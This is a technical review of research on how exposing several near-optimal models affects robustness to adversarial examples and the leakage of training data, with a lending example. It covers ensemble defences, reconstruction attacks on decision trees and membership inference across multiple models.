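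Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensembles. One trained its members on different ways of dividing the classes into two groups, and its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other combined networks that stored their numbers with different precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. These attacks were adaptive, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as constructed after the defence is fully specified, by someone who uses that knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to survive a strong adaptive attack before anyone can claim that it works, not that diversity is worthless.

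Their results concern ensembles whose members are all visible to the attacker, so they do not show that switching to a hidden model fails. They are still a reason for caution about the results for the ten animal models. Hsu and colleagues also used only ten attack steps on those models, although the steps were larger relative to the limit. A longer attack might lower the accuracy of the attacked model, the others or both.

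Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to give each network different weaknesses. They altered images to exploit the weak spots of each network in turn and trained the others to classify those images correctly. In a three-network ensemble, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. They also tested GAL, a method from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) that makes the networks' gradients point in different directions. More than 80% of the examples transferred between two of its three networks.

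Low transfer between members did not protect DVERGE from an attack on all of them together. *TRS*, which showed that models also need smooth gradients to limit transfer, compared several ensembles on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew every member and took 50 steps to fool their combined prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy with changes up to 0.01 | Accuracy with changes up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
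| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without smoothness | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

DVERGE's accuracy fell to 10.5% at a limit of 0.02, even though Yang and colleagues had measured its low transfer rate at a larger limit of about 0.03. They measured how often an attack on one member also fools another. An attacker who expects several models can search for a change that affects them all, which is much more effective. Even then, an operator that switches between networks instead of averaging them might find one that gives the right answer.

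TRS did best in this test, but its figures may also be too high, because the same test left ADP with 9.0% accuracy at a limit of 0.01, where Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to zero. TRS's advantage also depended on the attack. Against a simple one-step attack at a limit of 0.02, DVERGE scored higher than TRS (63.8% versus 44.2%).

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE's white-box robustness is "still quite low", because the method spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them. They therefore combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. The combination resisted transfer attacks better than adversarial training alone, but did worse against white-box attacks that made larger changes to the input. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, and that capacity used to make it different from the other members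 is not available to make it robust. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) instead uses the joint attack in training, creating examples meant to fool every member as well as the whole ensemble. Training on these examples gave the best robustness among the methods it compared.

### Rotation and random choice

A moving target defence rotates models so that the attacker is unsure which one they will face. Hsu and colleagues suggest using the Rashomon set as a ready supply of models for such defences, and cite Morphence (2021) and MTD-AD (2025) as examples. Rotation limits how long an attacker can refine an attack by querying the same model, but it defeats a finished attack only if that attack does not transfer to the next model.

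The animal models give a rough estimate of the benefit. If the operator picks one of the ten models at random for each photograph, and the attacker has prepared the photographs against one of them, the expected accuracy is about 60% (a tenth of the attacked model's 44.0% plus nine-tenths of the other models' 61.7%). This is 16 points better than always using the attacked model, but 37 points below the accuracy without an attack.

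An attacker who expects a defence to choose at random can do better by averaging over the possible choices at every step. Tramèr and colleagues did this to Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its developers had reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but averaging over the blends reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence. Mixup Inference randomises images rather than models, but averaging works the same way when a system draws its model at random. Averaging fails only where no single change to the input fools enough of the models, which is the condition Dbouk and Shanbhag derived for random switching to help.

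A lender that has already exposed several models could replace its current one and add the filter from Neo, Shan and colleagues' defence against stolen models. The filter would check whether a new application looks tailored to the old models.

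## Why does each further model reveal more about the training data?

Suppose the lender's training data covers only four past loans and records whether each borrower rents their home and whether they have ever paid late. These two yes-or-no features give four possible descriptions of each borrower, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. Someone who has seen no model cannot rule out any of them.

The lender then exposes three decision trees that show how many training records follow each branch.

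| Models exposed | What the newest model reveals | Possible tables | Share of these tables that include a renter who has paid late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 256 | 68% |
| One | Two borrowers rent | 96 | 75% |
| Two | Two borrowers have paid late | 36 | 83% |
| Three | Exactly one borrower does both | 24 | 100% |

After the first model, there are six ways to choose the two renters and 16 ways to fill in the other column, which makes 96 possible tables. The second model leaves six ways to fill in each column, or 36 tables. These two models give only the column totals, so the renters and the late payers could be the same two people. The third model shows that exactly one of the late payers is a renter, which leaves four ways to fill in the second column for each choice of renters, or 24 tables.

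Each of these 24 tables has one borrower who rents and has paid late, one who rents but has not paid late, one who has paid late but does not rent, and one who neither rents nor has paid late. The tables differ only in the order of their rows, which reveals nothing about the borrowers, so the outsider now knows the data. A fourth model that counted the renters again would give the outsider no new information.

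Larger tables are much harder to reconstruct. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of borrower, so an outsider could need up to 1,023 separate counts.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, turn this kind of counting into a measure of leakage. They treat every table that fits a model as equally likely and measure the remaining uncertainty as the logarithm of the number of these tables. Assuming the branch counts are available is realistic, since trees from the popular library scikit-learn include them. Ferry and colleagues also note that the share of possible tables containing a given profile estimates the chance that someone with that profile is in the data, as in the last column above.

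The paper's example has four records with three features, which can take six, two and three values. This allows about 1.7 million possible tables. A decision tree with two tests reduces the number to 24,576, provided that the outsider knows which leaf each record belongs to. The tree doesn't test the feature with two values, so that feature remains unknown in every record. A second tree that tests it could reveal those values.

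The leakage also varies from person to person. On the Adult dataset, Ferry and colleagues found that the largest rule lists removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people and more than 40% for the most exposed. Their figures are for single models only. A rule list reveals more features of a record that passes through more of its conditions. With several models, an outsider also has to match the rows of one reconstruction to those of another, which the third model made possible for the four loans.

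### How much one tree can hold

A single sparse decision tree reveals only a small part of a realistic training table. Theorem 4.1 of Hsu and colleagues bounds the mutual information between a tree and its training data, meaning the average number of bits by which seeing the tree reduces uncertainty about the data. For a tree with l leaves and d yes-or-no features, the mutual information is at most on the order of l log d.

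The proof counts the trees that the training algorithm could have produced, since a tree cannot convey more bits than it takes to pick it out from all of these. A tree with l leaves asks l − 1 questions. The number of possible shapes is a standard quantity called a Catalan number, written C(l − 1) here. Each question has at most 2d versions, and each leaf has two possible predictions. The number of trees is therefore at most

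C(l − 1) · (2d)^(l − 1) · 2^l.

With six leaves and 20 features, there are about 2.8 × 10¹¹ possible trees, so one tree can reveal at most about 38 bits about the training data. By comparison, a table of 1,000 loans with 20 features and an outcome for each has 21,000 yes-or-no entries. Doubling the number of features raises the limit to about 43 bits, while doubling the number of leaves raises it to about 86.

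The limits for several trees add up, so ten trees of this size can reveal at most 380 bits. About 8,500 of the 21,000 bits describe the order of the rows, which an outsider doesn't need. Recovering the other 12,500 bits would take about 330 trees if the entries were completely unpredictable. Real records are more predictable, so fewer trees might be enough. The theorem also doesn't cover any counts shown at the branches, each of which can reveal up to ten more bits in a dataset of this size.

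A low total does not protect every borrower, because 21 bits are enough to describe one person completely. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) compares the leaves of a tree to the cells of a published table. Organisations that publish statistics usually require a minimum number of people in each cell, and a leaf that holds a single borrower carries the same risk as a one-person cell. A large leaf can also be a risk if everyone in it defaulted, since anyone who knows that a borrower belongs there also knows that the borrower defaulted.

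Preen and Smith checked for such warning signs in more than 73,000 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings, and ran a membership attack on each. The models included single trees and groups of trees. Those with all the warning signs were nearly always vulnerable to some degree, so the checks can justify withholding a model. They cannot show that a model is safe, because models without the warning signs could also be vulnerable.

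This also weakens a second argument for the privacy of sparse models. Hsu and colleagues point out that sparse models often predict new records almost as well as their training records, and they cite a result that bounds an attacker's advantage by the gap between the two. Preen and Smith treat a large gap as sufficient but not necessary for membership leakage. The gap is an average, so it can be small even if a few unusual borrowers stand out clearly.

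### Averaging the exposed models

An outsider who sees only the predictions of several models can still average them. Theorem 5.6 of Hsu and colleagues bounds the gap between this average and the actual default rate in the training data.

Take one kind of applicant, x, and let p(x) be the share of such applicants in the training data who defaulted. The Rashomon set contains N models, whose predictions for x have a mean of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x). If the outsider sees m of these models, chosen at random, the expected distance between their average prediction and p(x) is at most

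√[(p(x) − μ(x))² + (N − m)σ²(x) / ((N − 1)m)].

The first term is the squared error of the average over the whole set, which stays the same however many models the outsider sees. The second term is the error from seeing only some of the models. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m and disappears once the outsider has seen them all.

Suppose 70% of these applicants defaulted, and the 1,000 models in the set give them a default probability of 0.65 on average, with a variance of 0.09.

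| Models exposed | Upper limit on the expected distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

The first few models add most of the information. If every model predicted exactly 0.65, the variance would be zero and the first model would reveal as much as all 1,000. By this measure, diversity makes a single model less informative, so each further model adds more, but it does not increase what the full set reveals about the default rate.

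A falling upper limit does not prove that the models leak anything. The same figures would apply to 1,000 models that had never used the borrowers' records and assigned random scores with a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.09. Averaging removes the differences between models, whatever caused them. The average reveals something about the data only if the models' mean is close to the true rate because they learned it. The theorem does not show this, because it takes the mean as given.

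A simulation by Hsu and colleagues has a similar weakness. They created five artificial populations with four yes-or-no features, drew samples of 100 records, and trained a Rashomon set on each sample. The more trees they averaged, the closer the average prediction came to the true rates in the population. However, they measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for any fixed collection of models, averaging more of them at random cannot increase the expected divergence. A comparison with what an outsider could guess without any models would be stronger evidence.

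The lender's example also assumes that the models output probabilities. If they output only yes or no, their average is the share of models that predict default. When 70% of a group default, an accurate model that makes the same prediction for everyone in the group predicts default for all of them, so the average may be close to 1. The outsider's estimate is then wrong by about 0.3, and seeing more models doesn't reduce the error.

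### Which models add something new

Theorem C.5 of Hsu and colleagues shows that a further model must differ from the earlier ones to improve the outsider's estimate. It assumes the best case for the outsider, who may give each exposed model whatever weight brings the average closest to the truth. A new model can then reduce the remaining distance by at most

the distance from the new model to the nearest weighted average of the old ones.

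Suppose two exposed models predict default probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a group of applicants whose true default rate is 0.7. A third model that predicts 0.55 adds nothing, because the outsider could already get this value by averaging the first two. A model that predicts 0.65 reduces the smallest error from 0.10 to 0.05. A model that predicts 0.3 differs more from the first two, but in the wrong direction, so it doesn't help.

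A further model must therefore differ from the earlier ones to leak information in this way, but differing does not guarantee that it will. Disagreement with the attacked model is likewise necessary but not sufficient for protection. Both results follow from the triangle inequality.

The theorem covers only what an outsider can learn by averaging predictions. Someone who can inspect the trees may also learn from two trees that always make the same predictions. For the four loans, suppose one tree tests first for renting and then for late payment, another tests in the reverse order, and both predict default only for a renter who has paid late. If the trees show their counts, the first shows how many borrowers rent, the second shows how many have paid late, and either one shows how many renters have paid late. Someone with both trees can therefore reconstruct the whole table.

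McTavish and colleagues found that Rashomon sets can contain many such pairs. If the lender exposes both members of a pair, it loses some privacy without gaining any robustness.

### Combining weak signs of membership

In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether an attacker can use several models together to tell if a particular person was in the training data. The models are trained on one dataset for different tasks, such as estimating age, gender and race from the same photographs. The attacker sees each model's answer about one person and guesses whether that person was a "member" of the training data. The attacker's advantage is the rate at which they guess "member" for members minus the rate at which they guess it for non-members.

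Their first theorem is that the advantage of the best possible attack never falls when the attacker sees another model, because the attacker can ignore the new model and repeat the earlier attack. This applies to any models, including those in a Rashomon set, but the gain may be zero. The theorem also doesn't cover real attackers, who may combine the models' answers badly and do worse with more of them.

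The second theorem adds the strong assumption that the signals from different models are independent, given whether the person was a member. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability for a member divided by its probability for a non-member. Independence allows the attacker to multiply these ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms.

Answers from several models can be convincing together even when each is too weak to act on alone. Suppose the attacker initially puts the chance of membership at 50%, and one of the lender's models gives an answer that is three times more probable for a member than for a non-member. The chance of membership rises to 75%. If three models each give such an answer, the combined ratio is 27 and the chance rises to 96%.

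Huang and colleagues describe each model's contribution to the sum as non-negative, which is true only on average and only for members. A particular answer can make a negative contribution. If the third model's answer were half as probable for a member as for a non-member, the combined ratio would fall from 9 to 4.5. For non-members, the contributions are negative on average, which is why more models help the attacker tell the two groups apart.

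Independence is unlikely in practice. A borrower with an unusual history may be hard for every model to predict, and another may be easy for all of them, whether or not either was in the data. The third theorem takes account of such correlations. Let wᵢ be the strength of the signal from model i, and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between the signals from models i and j, with ρᵢᵢ = 1. The amplification from combining k models is

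α = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ).

If all the models have equally strong signals and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to

α = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Three uncorrelated models give an amplification of 3. With a correlation of 0.5, three models give only 1.5, and adding more models can never raise it above 2. With a correlation of 1, the second and third models add nothing.

Amplification is the square of the average difference between members and non-members, divided by the variance of the combined signal. It is not the attacker's success rate, but it can be converted into an AUC if the signals follow normal distributions. If the two groups differ by one standard deviation in each model, one model gives an AUC of 0.76. Three models give 0.89 if their signals are uncorrelated and 0.81 if the correlation is 0.5.

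The proof also assumes that every model separates members from non-members equally well. Huang and colleagues set each model's signal strength equal to its standard deviation and call this only a change of scale, but rescaling multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so it cannot make them equal unless they already were. If one model separates the groups by one standard deviation and an uncorrelated model of equal variance does not separate them, adding their signals with equal weight halves the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio. The first theorem still holds, because a careful attacker would give the second model no weight.

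The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ also appears in the limit that Hsu and colleagues derived for majority votes, where ρ is the correlation between the models' failures under attack. Here, ρ is the correlation between their signals of membership. A high ρ makes extra models nearly useless to the defender in the first case and to the attacker in the second.

Models in a Rashomon set all learn the same task from the same records, so their membership signals are probably more correlated than those in Huang and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. Huang and colleagues' argument resembles the way privacy budgets add up under differential privacy, but it concerns ordinary models, which have no such budget.

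### Learning about a population and learning about a person

Removing one borrower from a large group would barely change the group's default rate, but membership inference depends on the difference one person's record makes. Theorem 5.6 concerns only the rate, so it does not show that exposing more models makes membership easier to infer.

The distinction disappears for small groups. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million kinds of applicant, so many of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers may each be the only one of their kind. The default rate for such a kind is that one borrower's outcome, either 0 or 1. A single tree with six leaves cannot reveal many individual outcomes, because it divides the borrowers into only six groups. Two such trees together can divide them into 36 groups, and four into 1,296, which is more than the number of borrowers.

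Hsu and colleagues still expect the risk to membership to be limited in large datasets, on the basis of their Theorem 5.5. It compares two datasets of n records that differ in at most K of them. Every model in the Rashomon set of one dataset also belongs to the Rashomon set of the other, provided that the second set has a tolerance larger by

2K / n.

Changing K of the n records can raise any model's error by at most K/n and lower the best model's error by at most K/n, so the gap between them widens by at most 2K/n. If the lender has 10,000 records and replaces one, raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0102 is enough to keep every model in the set. Hsu and colleagues conclude that publishing the set reveals almost the same information with or without a given person's record, and they compare this to the intuition behind differential privacy.

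The theorem does not provide that guarantee, because the lender would publish the set at one fixed tolerance. Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, its best tree misclassifies 200 of them, and the tolerance of 0.01 admits trees of the same size that misclassify up to 210. One tree misclassifies exactly 210. The lender now replaces a borrower whom both trees classified correctly with one whom only the best tree classifies correctly. The 210-error tree now misclassifies 211 and, if the lowest number of errors is still 200, drops out of the set.

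Differential privacy assumes that the attacker may know all the other records. Such an attacker can compute the Rashomon set for both versions of the data and check which set the lender published. Even if the two sets share every other tree, the borderline tree appears with probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, which no finite privacy budget allows.

The risk also grows with the number of exposed models. Suppose that one in every 1,000 trees in a very large set is there only because a particular borrower's record was in the training data. If the lender exposes one tree at random, the chance that it is one of these is 0.1%. With 100 trees, the chance that at least one of them is rises to about 10%, and with 1,000 trees to 63%. An attacker who knows the other records and sees such a tree can be certain that the borrower's record was in the data.

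Hsu and colleagues tested how stable the sets are by changing between 0.25% and 6% of the records in four datasets. They removed records from one cluster of similar people, duplicated the same number from another cluster, and flipped the outcome of each duplicate with probability one half. They recomputed the Rashomon set and counted how many of the original trees remained. According to their appendix, every tree remained when they raised the tolerance by 2K/n, as the theorem requires. When they kept the tolerance at 0.03, some trees dropped out, and more dropped out as the changes grew. The main text instead reports that with the raised tolerance "more than 80%" of the trees remained after a 6% change, which would contradict the theorem.

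The complete overlap is limited evidence. For a 6% change, the theorem raises the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.15, which admits much worse trees. The test also counted only the original trees that remained, not the new ones that entered, although an attacker could learn from either. Even the smallest change, 0.25%, would be 18 people in a dataset the size of COMPAS, while differential privacy concerns a change of one record.

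Few real attackers know every record but one, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean membership inference will succeed. An attacker who knows less about the other borrowers cannot be sure whether a particular tree is in the set because of the person they are looking for or because of someone else.

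## How much training data have attacks recovered from several models?

Some attacks on random forests have reconstructed an entire small training table without error. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that differ partly because the training algorithm considers only a random selection of features at each split. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called DRAFT, which needs white-box access to the trees, including the number of training records of each class at every node.

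### Rebuilding a table from its trees

DRAFT starts with a blank table that has one row for each training record. The unknowns in each row are the outcome, the value of every feature, and the leaf that the record reaches in each tree. The node counts are constraints. If a leaf holds three defaults and one repaid loan, the attack must assign exactly that many of each to it. A row in that leaf must also satisfy every condition on the path to it. Since a row has the same features in every tree, the conditions on its paths through different trees must be compatible.

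A count gives the number of records that followed a branch but doesn't identify them. In an example with four records, one tree shows that both records in the first class lack features 2 and 3, which determines four entries of the table. Another tree shows that exactly one of the two records in the second class has feature 2. To combine such facts, the attacker has to match the records across trees. DRAFT does this with a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that tries an assignment, works out what follows from it, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If every tree was trained on the full table, DRAFT returns the first table it finds that satisfies all the constraints.

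Many forests instead use bootstrap sampling, also called bagging, in which each tree learns from its own random draw. With 100 records, the algorithm draws 100 times and puts each record back before the next draw. A given record has a 37% chance of missing a tree's sample altogether, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. DRAFT therefore adds another unknown, the number of times b that each record appears in each tree, and allows up to seven appearances. Many tables may now fit the counts, so the solver looks for the one with the most probable draws, by maximising

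the sum of log p(b) over all records and trees,

where p(b) is the probability that a record appears b times. This score ignores whether the borrowers in the table are realistic. An attacker who knew which features usually occur together might do better.

Ferry and colleagues tested forests of 1 to 100 trees, each trained on 100 records from COMPAS, Adult or the credit-default dataset. They paired the reconstructed rows with the true ones to minimize the total number of differences. The reconstruction error is the share of yes-or-no entries that still differed.

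| Training of the forest | Reconstruction error as the number of trees grows |
|---|---|
| All records in every tree, no depth limit | Falls to zero, often within a few trees |
| All records in every tree, two levels of questions | Falls at first, then levels off |
| Bootstrap sampling | Falls to roughly 5–10%, then levels off |

Very shallow trees leave some errors in the recovered data because they can't reveal certain details, however many trees there are. Suppose four borrowers all repaid, and a table records whether each one rents, has paid late and owns a car. In one version of the table, one borrower has none of these features and each of the other three has a different pair. In another, one borrower has all three features and each of the others has a different single one. Both versions contain two renters, two late payers, two car owners and exactly one borrower with each pair of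 features. Every tree with two levels of questions would therefore show the same counts for both.

Bootstrap sampling protects the data differently, by hiding which records each tree used. To confirm this, Ferry and colleagues used the true table to get the best possible guess of how often each record reached each leaf. They then filled in the features that followed from this guess and deliberately got the rest wrong. The error still came close to zero in large forests. The trees in a Rashomon set computed by TreeFARMS lack this protection because they all learn from the same full table.

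The bootstrap results are also less certain than the others. For the deepest 100-tree forests on the credit-default data, the solver found no possible table within the time limit in four of the five runs, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver handled realistic cases well. It rebuilt 1,500 COMPAS records with zero error in about two hours from 100 trees trained without bootstrap sampling. On all three datasets, the time grew roughly with the square of the number of records. A limit in the solver's software kept the tests on the other two datasets below 1,000 records.

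This attack can work without severe overfitting. The forests trained on 1,500 COMPAS records were 70% accurate on those records and 65% accurate on new ones. Hsu and colleagues argue that sparse models protect membership because they predict training and new records about equally well, but that similarity offers little protection when an attacker can read the node counts.

An attacker who already knows some features of every borrower, for example from public records, makes fewer errors when reconstructing the remaining features. Knowing some borrowers' complete records did little to help recover the other borrowers' data from forests trained with bootstrap sampling.

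### Which trees from a Rashomon set leak most

Hsu and colleagues ran DRAFT on Rashomon sets for their six datasets. They drew 100 records from each dataset and listed the near-optimal trees with a depth of at most five. The sets contained between about 6,400 and 29,400 trees on average. They gave the attack up to 200 of these trees and repeated each test with five random samples.

The trees were chosen from the set using one of two strategies, both starting with the best tree. The "closest" strategy added the trees whose decisions differed least from the best tree's. The "farthest" strategy repeatedly added the tree that differed most from those already chosen. On all six datasets, the farthest trees gave a lower reconstruction error, so they leaked more. Since both strategies expose the same number of trees, this is the most direct evidence that diversity among alternative models for the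 same task affects leakage.

In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues ranked the trees by distance from the best one and took them at even intervals, for example every tenth tree. These trees leaked more than the farthest ones, which complicates the earlier result. Trees chosen at random leaked about as much as the evenly spaced ones. A lender that releases an arbitrary sample of its good models may therefore expose more training data than one that releases the most dissimilar models.

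Hsu and colleagues suggest that the closest and farthest strategies both concentrate on particular regions of the set, while even spacing covers all of it. The selection rule may be part of the reason. According to the appendix, the farthest strategy maximises the average distance from the trees already chosen, which doesn't prevent near-copies. Suppose the first two trees disagree on 10% of records. A third tree that makes the same decisions as the first has an average distance of 5% from the two. A tree that agrees with the first on half of the disputed records and with the second on the other half has the same average distance, although it copies neither.

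The distance also compares the trees' decisions, whereas DRAFT uses the counts at their nodes, which can differ even when the decisions are the same. Disagreement is therefore only a rough guide to how much another tree will leak.

Sparsity has a similarly mixed effect. The tree with the fewest leaves leaked less than the tree with the most, as the limit on the information in a single tree would suggest. But as Hsu and colleagues added more trees of each kind, the sparse collection eventually leaked more than the dense one. They suggest, but did not test, that sparse trees may have more varied structures while dense ones may repeat much of the same information. If so, a lender can't judge the risk of releasing the trees by checking that each one is small.

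The small samples probably make the leakage look worse than it would be for a real lender. Each leaf carried a penalty of 0.01 to 0.02, so with 100 records, an extra leaf is worth adding if it corrects more than one or two mistakes. Single borrowers can therefore shape the tree's structure. With 10,000 records and a penalty of 0.01, the leaf would have to correct more than 100 mistakes. DRAFT also worked on larger tables in Ferry and colleagues' tests, but those forests had no depth limit and could keep splitting until they isolated small groups of people.

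Both teams compare their attacks with a baseline that fills in features at random, ignoring how common each value is. If 90% of borrowers have no late payments, an attacker who enters "none" for everyone gets 90% of that column right without seeing any model. An attack may therefore beat the random baseline partly because it reflects general facts about the population. It is much harder to explain an exact reconstruction of a large table this way.

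### Several networks trained for the same task

Neural networks have no node counts, so experiments on them mostly measure membership inference. The closest match to the lender's situation is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained for the same task on the same data but from different random starting weights. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021) attacked single networks and ensembles of 2, 5 and 10 networks in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*.

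On most of the datasets tested, larger ensembles were more accurate but also leaked more to attacks that use the model's confidence. The main reason was that more of the networks agreed on the correct class for a training record than for a new one, and averaging their outputs turned this difference into a difference in confidence.

Suppose a network gives the right answer a confidence of 0.95 when it classifies a record correctly and 0.2 when it doesn't. All ten networks classify a training record correctly, but only seven classify a new record correctly. A single network will most likely give both records 0.95, so the attacker can't tell them apart. The ensemble gives the training record 0.95 and the new one about 0.73.

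For one class of CIFAR-10 images, Rezaei and colleagues compared models' confidence on training images with their confidence on new ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.23 for a single network and 0.30 for an ensemble of ten. In several cases, the ensemble leaked more than a single network even though its accuracy differed less between training and new records.

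Diversity also mattered here. On Adult, a dataset of Texas hospital records and the MNIST handwritten digits, the networks hardly disagreed, and combining them barely changed accuracy or leakage. Leakage also depended on how long the networks had trained. Networks that stopped training early had learned mostly general patterns, so they agreed about as often on new records as on the ones they had trained on.

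One kind of attack, the sampling attack, often became weaker against ensembles. It slightly alters a record 50 times and counts how often the predicted label changes, on the assumption that a model's predictions are more stable around its training records. An ensemble's predictions are more stable around all records, so the count reveals less about which ones were used in training. This stability also helps ensembles resist adversarial examples.

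These attackers saw only the average of the ten networks' answers. An attacker who could query each network separately could compute that average and run the same attack, so exposing the networks individually would be at least as risky. However, the attacker in the confidence attacks started with a large advantage, already knowing 80% of the training records and having to identify only the rest.

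Rezaei and colleagues also found a way for the operator to reduce the leak without retraining. The ensemble chooses its answer as before, but reports the confidence of the most confident network that agrees with that answer. With this change, the attacks often did little better than guessing. But on the CIFAR-10 class above, the divergence fell only to 0.26, still higher than for a single network. The method also depends on hiding the individual networks' outputs.

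Hsu and colleagues tried a membership attack on small neural networks that were all near-optimal for the same task. They used three small standard datasets (Iris, Seeds and Wine) and guessed that a record was in the training data when the loss on it was below a threshold. Leakage sometimes increased with the number of networks, and the pattern depended on the dataset. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' theorem that adding another model never weakens the best possible attack, because a loss threshold may be far from the best attack.

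### Several networks trained for different tasks

Models trained for different tasks on the same people's records can also leak more together than any one of them alone. PRIME, an attack by Huang and colleagues, exploits this with only black-box access to each model.

The attacker first collects their own records from the same kind of population and trains five shadow models for each task to imitate the real models. The shadow models form five groups, each with one model per task. All the models in a group are trained on the same selection of records, so the attacker knows whether a record was in the training data of all of them or none.

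Next, the attacker turns each model's answer into a short list of numbers. For a model that estimates age, these are the estimate, its squared error and its absolute error. For a model that chooses among several classes, they include the probability of each class, the loss, the highest probability and the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is. The attacker needs the person's true age and other labels to calculate the errors and losses. PRIME joins the lists from all the tasks and trains a classifier on the shadow models' answers to separate members from non-members. The attacker then queries the real models about the target and gives their answers to this classifier.

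| Training data | Tasks | AUC, best single model | AUC, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, photographs of faces | Age, gender, race | 0.793 | 0.925 |
| FairFace, photographs of faces | Age, gender, race | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | Gender, open mouth, big nose | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| HAM10000, images of skin lesions | Diagnosis, age, place on the body | 0.829 | 0.886 |
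| Blog posts | Gender, age, star sign | 0.832 | 0.888 |

The blog models were three separately fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The paper's text gives their best single AUC as 0.742, but its results table and stated 6.7% improvement both correspond to 0.832.

An attack with an AUC of 0.925 can still be unreliable at identifying members. On UTKFace, when PRIME wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it correctly flagged 10.5% of members, compared with 5.1% for the best single model. Suppose an attacker with these rates checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The attacker would correctly flag 105 members but also wrongly flag 990 non-members. The attack is much more useful to someone who already has a short list of likely members.

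In a separate experiment on CelebA, AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.706 with four, 0.743 with five and 0.782 with six. The tasks used for the three models had given an AUC of 0.732 in the main experiment, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. That difference is more than half as large as the gain from three to six models, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

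They also tested whether models that represent the data differently help the attacker more. Starting with the model for gender, they added one other CelebA model at a time. Adding the model for big noses, whose internal representation differed most from the gender model's, raised the AUC by 0.158, while adding the model for hats, which differed least, raised it by 0.017. In 14 of the 15 pairs among the six models tested, the model that differed more from the gender model also raised the AUC more.

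However, the model for big noses also leaked much more on its own. In the main experiment, the attack on it had an AUC of 0.649, against 0.521 for the gender model. If the gender model's AUC was about the same in this test, the AUC for the two together was roughly 0.68, only slightly higher than for the nose model alone. Most of the apparent gain from diversity may therefore have come from adding a leakier model.

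These results are only indirect evidence about a Rashomon set, because PRIME's models do different tasks, while the models in a Rashomon set do the same task, such as deciding loans, about equally well. Some of PRIME's tasks also encourage memorisation. The language model that leaked most predicted writers' star signs from blog posts, which usually contain little evidence of them. The skin model that leaked most predicted where on the body a lesion was, and was right only 29% of the time. Sparse trees chosen because they generalise well should memorise less, although their node counts create a risk that PRIME's models do not have.

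### Successive versions of one model

A lender that retrains its model every month also exposes several models, even if it uses only one at a time. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers who can query the versions before and after an update and want to know whether a person's record was in the new batch of training data.

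Suppose the lender publishes the mean income of 990 borrowers as 50,000, then adds ten borrowers and publishes the new mean as 50,100. The total has risen from 49.5 million to 50.1 million, so the two means together reveal that the ten new borrowers earn 60,000 on average. If the lender publishes means for many features, the attacker can check how closely a particular person's record matches the means for those ten. Jagielski and colleagues note that this works when there are far more features than people in the group, so it can succeed for the ten new borrowers even if it would fail for all 1,000.

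The attack on trained models runs an ordinary membership attack on both versions of a model and combines the two confidence scores. On FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it was 79% accurate, compared with 52% without the updates and 50% for guessing. Combining only the two attacks' yes-or-no results gave no advantage.

The leakage was greater when the new data differed more from the old. This is a problem for the lender, because a change in its applicants is a common reason to retrain. Updating the model on all the data leaked less than updating it on the new records alone for small batches, but more for large ones.

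A Rashomon set computed once from a fixed table avoids this leak because switching between its models adds no new borrowers whose records an outsider could isolate. The risk returns if the lender recomputes the set after adding recent loans and exposes models from both the old and new sets.

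## How is the trade-off measured, and what do the curves show?

Hsu and colleagues plot robustness and privacy on one graph by scoring the same groups of trees on both. They draw 100 records from a dataset, list the near-optimal trees for those records, and sort the trees by how often their decisions differ from the best tree's. They then form groups of increasing size by picking trees at even intervals along this ordering. With 1,000 trees, for example, a group of three contains the trees ranked 1, 500 and 1,000, and a group of 100 contains every tenth tree.

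Each group is one point on the graph. Its privacy score is the error that the reconstruction attack DRAFT makes when given every tree in the group. For the robustness score, Hsu and colleagues attack only the best tree in the whole set, flipping at most one yes-or-no feature in each record, and then test all the group's trees on the altered records. The group's score is the accuracy of the tree that does best on this test. If 99 trees fail completely and one gets 80% of the altered records right, the group scores 80%.

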